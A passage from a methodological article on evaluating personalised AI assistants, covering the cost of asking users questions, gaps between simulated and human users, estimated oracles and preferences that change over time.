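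### What a question costs the user

The oracle gets its information without asking the user, while an assistant may have to take up the user's time to obtain it. In the brief-or-detailed example, the assistant that asks would score 9.2 without the 1-point deduction for its question, and its share would be 75% instead of 44%. CAPE's percentages likewise include no deduction for the user's five replies.

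Pădurean and colleagues report the number of questions alongside the quality of the result. Their method, UserAlign, shows the user two responses at a time from a fixed pool and asks which is better. It tracks all the preferences that are consistent with the replies so far. It then pairs its current best response with the one that could still prove better by the largest margin, and stops when that margin falls below a chosen threshold. In simulated experiments, Pădurean and colleagues varied the threshold and plotted, for each number of comparisons, how often users preferred the final response to the language model's default. The oracle is a flat line on these plots because it needs no comparisons.

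UserAlign's results with human participants show how quickly the benefit of further questions can fall. When participants played an assigned persona and asked for food recommendations, UserAlign's choice beat the default 82.5% of the time after five comparisons and 89.2% after ten. Returning the default counts as 50%, so the first five comparisons added an average of 6.5 points each and the next five only 1.3. If a comparison must add at least two points to be worth the user's effort, the assistant should stop at five, although ten would bring it closer to an oracle. When participants chose images by their own tastes, going from 10 to 20 comparisons raised the win rate from 79.8% to 82.4%, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

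Park, Donahue and Raghavan (2026), in *When to Ask a Question*, calculate how many questions an assistant should ask in a simple model. A user has $n$ yes-or-no preferences and belongs to one of two groups. One group starts with "yes" to everything and the other with "no", but each preference has a probability $p$ of being reversed. The assistant asks about $k$ preferences and guesses the rest. If it guesses $B$ of them wrong, the user's utility is

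$$U=n-k-B,$$

so a question costs as much as a correct preference is worth.

Suppose there are ten preferences, the groups are equally common and $p$ is 10%. An assistant that asks nothing gets half the preferences wrong, for an average utility of 5. After one question, it should assume that the other nine preferences match the reply, which each does 82% of the time. Subtracting 1 for the question and 1.62 for the expected errors gives an average utility of 10 − 1 − 1.62 = 7.38. A second question would lower the average to 6.56. The best assistant therefore asks one question and gets 48% of the way from 5 to the oracle's 10.

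If the evaluator didn't subtract the utility users lose by answering questions, that assistant's share would be 68%. An assistant that asked about all ten preferences would get 100%, but its users would have a utility of 0, less than if it had asked nothing. When people vary more within each group, even one question may not be worthwhile. With ten preferences, asking one question raises users' utility only if $p$ is below one third.

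An average can also hide which users benefit. Suppose 90% of users belong to one group, and all users share their own group's preferences. An assistant that guesses the majority's preferences without asking gives the majority a utility of 10 and everyone else 0, for an average of 9. An assistant that asks one question gives everyone 9. An evaluator who looks only at the average has no reason to prefer the second assistant, even though it serves both groups.

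Park and colleagues found a similar conflict in 5,000 people's rankings of ten kinds of sushi, where the assistant had to identify each person's two favourites. When the penalty for each question was 0.3 of the value of a correct preference, asking four questions gave the highest average utility but favoured people with common tastes. As they gave more weight to the users who did worst, the best number of questions rose to nine and then to all ten. But in their theoretical model, which has a larger penalty per question, giving very heavy weight to the worst-off users eventually makes it best to ask nothing.

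### What a report should state

Readers can recalculate the percentage with a different floor or ceiling only if the report gives all the raw scores. These should include the scores of a generic answer and of a strong assistant that asks no questions, such as Bose and colleagues' population average. Separate results for each group of users would show whether the assistant serves some groups poorly despite a good average.

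The report also has to state what information the oracle received and whether its policy is provably optimal. Ma and colleagues, for example, gave their oracle the scoring rubric, which sets a different kind of ceiling than a user's history would. If the oracle is just a language model with a longer prompt, "oracle condition" is a more accurate label than "upper bound".

Readers need to know how many questions the assistant asked on average, and its score before and after any penalty for asking them. When nobody knows the right penalty, a curve of scores against the number of questions, like Pădurean and colleagues', lets readers apply their own.

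To estimate uncertainty, the evaluator should run the generic, tested and oracle agents on the same tasks and users, then repeatedly draw random samples of those tasks and recalculate the share each time. All three scores must come from the same sample, so that an unusually hard set of tasks affects them all. If several users share a problem, the evaluator should sample whole problems. PrefDisco's 1,000 conversations per benchmark come from only 100 problems, so they provide less independent evidence than conversations about 1,000 separate problems would. If the recalculated shares jump between large positive and negative values, the oracle gap is too small to divide by, and the report should give the difference in points instead.

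## What does the comparison show when no one can read the user's true state?

When no one can read a user's true state, an oracle comparison measures how much an assistant would gain from a description of that user. In a simulation, the description is correct because the evaluator wrote it and the simulated user follows it. A description of a real person is an estimate that can be wrong or leave out what the person cares about today.

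### One profile with three uses

*Do LLMs Recognize Your Latent Preferences?* (Tsaknakis, Song et al., 2025) tests whether assistants can discover preferences that users don't mention. In one task, each simulated user has a question, such as which restaurants to try in Mumbai, and a list of one to three preferences, such as avoiding spicy food. GPT-4o plays the user and answers the assistant's questions truthfully. GPT-4o also judges the assistant's responses, and counts a response as a success if it satisfies every preference on the list.

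The benchmark has no oracle condition, but an evaluator could easily add one by putting the list in the assistant's prompt. The user would then act on the same list that the oracle reads and the judge grades against. An oracle might succeed just by repeating the list, for example by describing every restaurant it names as suitable for someone who avoids spicy food. A judge that reads only the text cannot check that claim against the menus.

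Such a list also omits preferences that appear in the published conversations. The visitor to Mumbai especially likes Indian, Italian and Chinese food when GPT-4o-mini is the assistant, but wants to try dishes from Maharashtra when the assistant is Qwen-2.5-7B. Neither preference is on the list, so GPT-4o apparently invented both during the conversations, and an assistant that ignored them could still pass.

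PrefDisco and *Personalized RewardBench* do include oracles, and each oracle reads the profile or rubric that determines the score.

The upper bound still holds in these tests, but only for the judge's score. Suppose a real person has ten equally important preferences, and the written profile contains three of them. On average, a generic answer satisfies half of the preferences, whether or not they are in the profile. An oracle with the profile satisfies all three preferences in it and half of the other seven, or 6.5 in total. The judge checks only the profile, so it scores the generic answer at 50% and the oracle at 100%. The share of the person's preferences that are satisfied rises only from 50% to 65%.

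Another assistant might talk to this person and learn four preferences that the profile omits. If it satisfies those four and half of the other six, it satisfies seven out of ten and serves the person better than the oracle does, but the judge would still give it 50%.

An evaluator can take a generic answer, add a sentence that restates the profile, and measure how the judge's score changes. If the score rises, some of the oracle's advantage comes from repeating the profile. The evaluator still has to ask people whether the profile covers what matters.

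### How simulated users differ from people

Two studies replaced the simulated users in τ-bench with people. In this test, an agent handles customer-service requests for an airline and an online shop. Each customer follows written instructions, and a program checks whether the agent made the right changes to a database.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people and 31 language models play the customers in the same 165 tasks. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and in up to 77.8% with language models. It succeeded more often with most general-purpose models than with people, but less often with four models trained specifically to imitate users or characters. Zhou and colleagues attribute the lower success rates to these four models' difficulty in following complex instructions.

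The simulated customers were more polite and less terse than people. With GPT-4o as the customer, 49.0% of messages were polite and 1.0% were short, compared with 15.3% and 29.0% for people. Simulated customers also volunteered more information. In an example from Zhou and colleagues, one gives a full name, email address and order number at once, whereas a real customer would typically give only a first name. *UserProxyBench* (2026) describes a simulated user who provides a phone number before the agent asks for it, so the agent skips the information gathering that the task was designed to require.

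Users who reveal their state without being asked probably make the gap between an ordinary assistant and an oracle too small, because the assistant learns most of what the oracle knows. The users in Tsaknakis and colleagues' test volunteer nothing, which could make the gap too large. Neither τ-bench study included an oracle condition, so the size of these effects is unknown.

In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) ran every retail task five times with GPT-4o as both agent and customer. They chose three tasks at each of the six possible success rates, then recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria to act as customers in those 18 tasks. With American participants, the agent succeeded 30.8% of the time on tasks it had always failed with simulated customers, and only 39.0% of the time on tasks where it had succeeded in three of the five simulated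 runs.

Selection partly explains the first difference, because the same five runs were used to sort the tasks and to calculate the simulated success rates. A task with a true success rate of 20% fails all five runs about a third of the time. Selection doesn't explain the second difference, though three tasks are not much evidence. The agent averaged 67.8% over all retail tasks, so new runs of tasks that scored 60% should on average have scored slightly higher.

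Simulated customers also represented some groups better than others. The agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with speakers of African American Vernacular English. Across difficulty levels, the difference from the simulated success rates averaged 11.7 points for the first group and 20.3 for the second. A single ceiling from simulated users could therefore be much less accurate for some groups than for others. The ceiling also depends on which model plays the user. When Seshadri and colleagues changed only that model, from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Sonnet 4.5, the agent's success rate rose from 67.0% to 75.9%.

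Language models judge agents differently than people do, too. Zhou and colleagues had GPT-5.1 complete the same survey as the human customers, with three to five options per question. It rated the agent 1.11 points higher for human-likeness than the customers did, but 0.15 points lower for task success. The customers' judgments also differed from the results of the database check. They considered the agent successful in 70.6% of the conversations that failed the check, and unsuccessful or only partly successful in 33% of those that passed.

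Making a simulator more realistic is difficult. Zhou and colleagues combined their comparisons of behaviour, outcomes and ratings into an index from 0 to 100. Separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with each other, and the best simulator scored 76.0. In a small trial, the researchers told GPT-5-mini how real customers behave. Some features of its behaviour became more human, but its overall score fell from 70.9 to 64.6. Another approach is to base simulated users on a study of real ones, as *LLM Agent Meets Agentic AI* (2025) does for shoppers.

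Even the human participants in both τ-bench studies played customers whose goals the researchers had written. The results show how people express a goal they are given, which may differ from how they express their own. Pădurean and colleagues had no true state to give an oracle when they let people choose images by their own tastes.

### Substitutes for a real person's state

An evaluator who wants an oracle condition for real people has to estimate their preferences. The simplest way is to ask them, but people's choices often differ from their stated preferences, as they did in Qiu and colleagues' flight study.

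The evaluator can instead wait and see what the person chooses. This is direct evidence about that choice, but the assistant may have influenced it, and the person may have picked the least bad of several poor options. The evaluator can also build a profile from the person's behaviour on other occasions and use it to predict their behaviour on the occasion being tested.

*FrankenReport* (Jiang, Ramos and colleagues, 2026) uses this last method. The FrankenReport system writes long reports and decides how much work to do on each section. It can stop after a quick "Sketch", after a "Verify" draft based on one round of searching, or after a full "Expand" draft. Stopping early saves time and computation, so it is useful to know which draft a user would prefer.

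One hundred people rated the three drafts of each section from 1 to 5, without knowing which was which, and gave reasons for their highest and lowest ratings. To build the oracle, Jiang and colleagues took up to ten reports rated by one person and set one aside. A language model summarised the person's preferences from their ratings and reasons for the other reports. It then read the three drafts of each section in the report that had been set aside and predicted which one the person had rated highest. Jiang and colleagues also checked whether it correctly predicted that the person preferred a later draft to the Sketch.

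| Predictor | Correct draft | Correct on whether the Sketch needs improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Majority baseline | 40.6% | 71.6% |
| Oracle with GPT-5-mini | 64.9% | 81.1% |
| The same, also told how familiar the person is with the topic | 64.0% | 81.5% |
| Oracle with GPT-5.1 | 67.6% | 82.0% |

Jiang and colleagues conclude that real users' preferences are identifiable. The oracle clearly beats the baseline, but it has both the person's profile and the text of the drafts, and the baseline has neither. Some drafts are better for almost everyone. The participants' ratings agreed moderately (0.43 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), and a combination of five automatic quality scores correlated at 0.58 with the combined human ratings. A model with no information about the person might therefore beat 40.6% by choosing the best-written draft. To measure the value of the profile, Jiang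 and colleagues could give the model the same drafts with no profile, or with another person's.

### Does FrankenReport approach its oracle in five rounds?

The deployed version of FrankenReport can't read every draft before deciding when to stop. It represents each user by a list of weights, $\theta$, on coherence, engagingness, informativeness, factuality and organisation. If $q^{(k)}$ contains the predicted quality scores of draft $k$, the model assumes that the user picks

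$$k^*=\arg\max_k\big(\theta^\top q^{(k)}+\varepsilon\big),$$

where $\varepsilon$ is random noise. After each choice, it revises its estimate of the weights.

Jiang and colleagues report that this online model comes close to the oracle's accuracy within about five rounds. But the oracle predicted real people's ratings, while the online model predicted the choices of ten simulated users with randomly drawn weights. The simulated users chose by the formula above, though real people may not follow any such rule. The online model already had that formula, so it only had to estimate each simulated user's weights.

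The researchers also tested the online model on the real participants' ratings. Compared with equal weights for everyone, weights learned from each person's ratings on earlier topics selected drafts that the person rated 0.042 points higher on the five-point scale. The gain was 0.119 when the researchers fitted the weights to all of a person's ratings, including those the model then had to predict. Most participants had rated five topics or fewer, so the online model had little to learn from. Still, these results don't show that the online model approaches the oracle's accuracy for real people.

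### Why the estimated oracle isn't a ceiling

Jiang and colleagues describe the oracle as an upper bound because it receives more information than the online model, but it may not make the best use of that information. GPT-5-mini's accuracy in selecting the right draft was 0.9 points lower when it also knew the person's familiarity with the topic. The difference may be due to chance, but nothing suggests that GPT-5-mini's predictions are optimal.

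A more basic problem is that the profile describes what the person liked in other reports. Someone who usually prefers short sections may want a full account of a disease that a relative has just developed. An agent that knew what the person wanted from this report could score higher than the oracle's 67.6%.

The real ceiling could also be close to 67.6% if people's ratings are inconsistent. An evaluator could estimate it by having people rate the same drafts again after a few weeks. Suppose each person picks their usual favourite with probability $p$ and otherwise picks one of the other two drafts at random. Two ratings of the same section then agree with probability

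$$p^2+\frac{(1-p)^2}{2}.$$

If agreement were 51%, $p$ would be 67.6%, so no predictor could do better than the oracle. If agreement were 80%, the best possible predictor would reach about 89%.

### Preferences that form during the conversation

The discussion so far assumes that a person has a true state, even if no one can read it. *HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) cites the psychologist Paul Slovic (1995), among others, for the view that people partly construct their preferences when they need them. If so, before the conversation begins, a person may not yet have a preference to discover.

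*Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (Ma, Qu and colleagues, 2025) adapts the assistance game to this view. Its *open-universe assistance game* replaces the fixed $\theta$ with a set of goals that can grow, shrink and change at every step. For example, a user may start out wanting to buy ingredients for a cake, then decide on a vanilla cake for 12 people, and rule out dairy only when the assistant asks. The reward is the number of current goals the assistant has satisfied.

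No one can list all the possible goals in advance, so exact inference is impractical. Ma and colleagues' method, GOOD, has a language model propose sets of goals after each round of dialogue and remove those that no longer seem likely. In one version, the model also judges which of two goal sets is more likely given the conversation, and repeats this for other pairs. A set that wins three comparisons and loses one scores 0.75. The assistant acts on sets with high and reasonably certain scores, and can ask about the others.

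Ma and colleagues report that in shopping, household robotics and coding, GOOD served users' intentions better than methods without explicit goals. However, the evaluation still relied on user profiles written in advance, which a generator followed to produce the test conversations.

If preferences form during the conversation, an evaluator can easily give the oracle too much information. Suppose users have no opinion about answer length until they have read an answer, and 60% then decide that they wanted a brief one. If the evaluator writes profiles from the finished conversations and gives them to the oracle at the start, the oracle scores 10, while an assistant that always answers briefly scores 6.8. A state oracle, which knows only what is true at the time, would also score 6.8 on the first answer. The extra 3.2 points come from knowing preferences that had not yet formed. Asking users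 first would not have helped, because they had no preference to report.

The assistant can also change what the user wants. Suppose that 60% of users want brief answers from the start and 40% want detailed ones, but half of the second group come to like brief answers after receiving several. An assistant that always answers briefly then satisfies 80% of users by their final preferences and scores 8.4, although it still scores 6.8 by their original preferences. If everyone in the second group came to like brief answers, the assistant would match the oracle's score of 10 without learning anything about its users.

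The evaluator has to decide whether to score an assistant by the user's original preferences or their final ones. Using the final preferences rewards an assistant for persuading people to want what it already provides, while using the original ones penalises an assistant that introduces someone to a kind of answer they turn out to like better. Both scores are worth reporting, along with how much preferences change among similar people who don't use the assistant.

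Li and colleagues studied how preferences change in everyday life. Over 13 weeks, 160 people described events they had planned. For each event, they rated six preferences it might affect, once before the event and again two weeks later. For 17.5% of the 470 events with complete ratings, two to five of the six preferences moved by at least three points on a seven-point scale.

The events may not have caused all of these changes. People's ratings vary even when nothing has happened, and the published percentage has no comparison group. Planned events that fell through could provide one. Whatever the cause, a profile that was accurate at the start of the study would have been out of date for some participants a few weeks later.

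### What a simulated ceiling can still test

Defenders of simulation can accept all of this and still use the oracle to test parts of an assistant under stated assumptions. With a simulated user, the evaluator can repeat the same conversation with and without one fact, which wouldn't work with a real person because they would remember the first attempt.

Some failures in simulation don't depend on whether the user is realistic. A human user with the same request wouldn't have prevented the failed clicks and endless loops of AdaptArena's agents. Success is weaker evidence, because a cooperative simulated user may have made the task too easy.

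Zhou and colleagues recommend comparing agents broadly with simulated users, then having people complete a smaller set of easy and hard tasks from each domain. Evaluators should report whether the ranking of agents stays the same. For an oracle comparison, evaluators could also give some participants an assistant that has read their stated preferences. Comparing it with an ordinary assistant would show whether the information helps people as well as simulated users.

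### What the assistant is entitled to believe

An evaluator can also avoid needing the user's hidden state by asking what the evidence so far justifies. Dey, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Personalization Under Preference Epistemic Uncertainty*, label a preference at each turn according to the evidence for it. A preference is *established* if the user has stated it and nothing contradicts it, *uncertain* if the evidence is ambiguous, and *revised* if newer evidence has replaced it. For example, a preference for savoury food is established when the user states it, uncertain when they later mention exploring local bakeries, and revised when they say they have come to enjoy something sweet. These labels do not depend on what the user privately wants.

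Dey and colleagues distinguish five strategies an assistant can use: act on a user's preference, ask for missing information, check whether the preference still holds, offer several options, or change its behaviour to fit new evidence. Three annotators read each of 500 dialogues and chose between replies that used different strategies. When the preference was established, they chose the reply that acted on it 90.4% of the time. This fell to 8.5% when the preference was uncertain and 6.2% when the user had revised it.

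From these choices, the researchers defined acceptable strategies for each label. If a preference is established, the assistant must act on it. If it is uncertain, the assistant may ask, check or offer options. If it has been revised, the assistant may do anything except act on the old preference. The researchers then tested eight language models on 25,006 turns with simulated users in five languages. The models either picked one of four replies, two of which were acceptable, or wrote their own.

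| Evidence for the preference | Acceptable when picking a reply | Acceptable when writing a reply | Random choice among the five strategies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Established | 90.3% | 83.1% | 20% |
| Uncertain | 82.4% | 36.9% | 60% |
| Revised | 83.5% | 47.9% | 80% |

The last column follows from the number of acceptable strategies. When the evidence was uncertain or revised, the models' own replies did worse than a random choice of strategy would have. The models acted on the old preference in 59% of replies under uncertainty and 52% after a revision.

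Dey and colleagues also tried two kinds of oracle help. Giving the models a structured history of the user's preferences had almost no effect on which strategy they chose, so missing facts about the user don't explain the failure. When the researchers told the models which strategy was right, the models used it in 95% of turns. This second oracle gives away the correct choice, but its success shows that the models can carry out the strategies and fail mostly at choosing between them.

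The labels remove only some of the problems with simulation. The simulated user still judged whether replies were acceptable overall, and the scoring has no penalty for taking up the user's time. An assistant that always asked a question would score 100% on uncertain and revised preferences and fail only on established ones.

In HorizonBench, the assistant has to infer the user's new preference, which takes more than caution. Li and colleagues argue that real conversations can't provide the correct answer, since the same history could come from several different sequences of preferences. They therefore generate the preferences first, then use them to write roughly six months of conversations. In one example, a user enjoys Socratic discussion but prefers direct advice after becoming a chief executive. She mentions the new job without stating the new preference. The assistant later has to choose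 among five replies, one of which fits her old preference.

The best of 25 models, Claude Opus 4.5, answered 52.8% of the 4,245 questions correctly. All 25 did worse when the preference had changed, but by only 2.7 points on average, so most of their errors have other causes. One is that Li and colleagues kept only questions that five models had answered wrongly without the history.

Two newer models answered 200 questions about changed preferences, given only the relevant conversations. GPT-6 Astra was right on 27.0% and Gemini 4 Argon on 58.0%. Adding one sentence that stated the change, which is an oracle condition, raised these scores by 22 and 11 points. Even then, GPT-6 Astra chose the wrong reply in about half of cases and Gemini 4 Argon in about a third. Some replies may express their intended preference poorly, because the same models could identify that preference only about 82%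 of the time when shown just the reply.

Whether an assistant is justified in inferring the change is a separate question. For 60 questions, Li and colleagues showed three annotators the old preference and the conversation about the life event. A majority picked the intended new preference on 86.7% of them. AdaptArena's annotators could likewise usually infer preferences from past sessions. But in the study of real people, fewer than one in five life events were followed by a large change in several preferences. An assistant that knows only about the promotion can reasonably suspect a change but has little reason to be sure of it. Under Dey and colleagues' labels, it should ask the new chief executive whether she still wants a Socratic discussion, but HorizonBench's five replies don't include that question.
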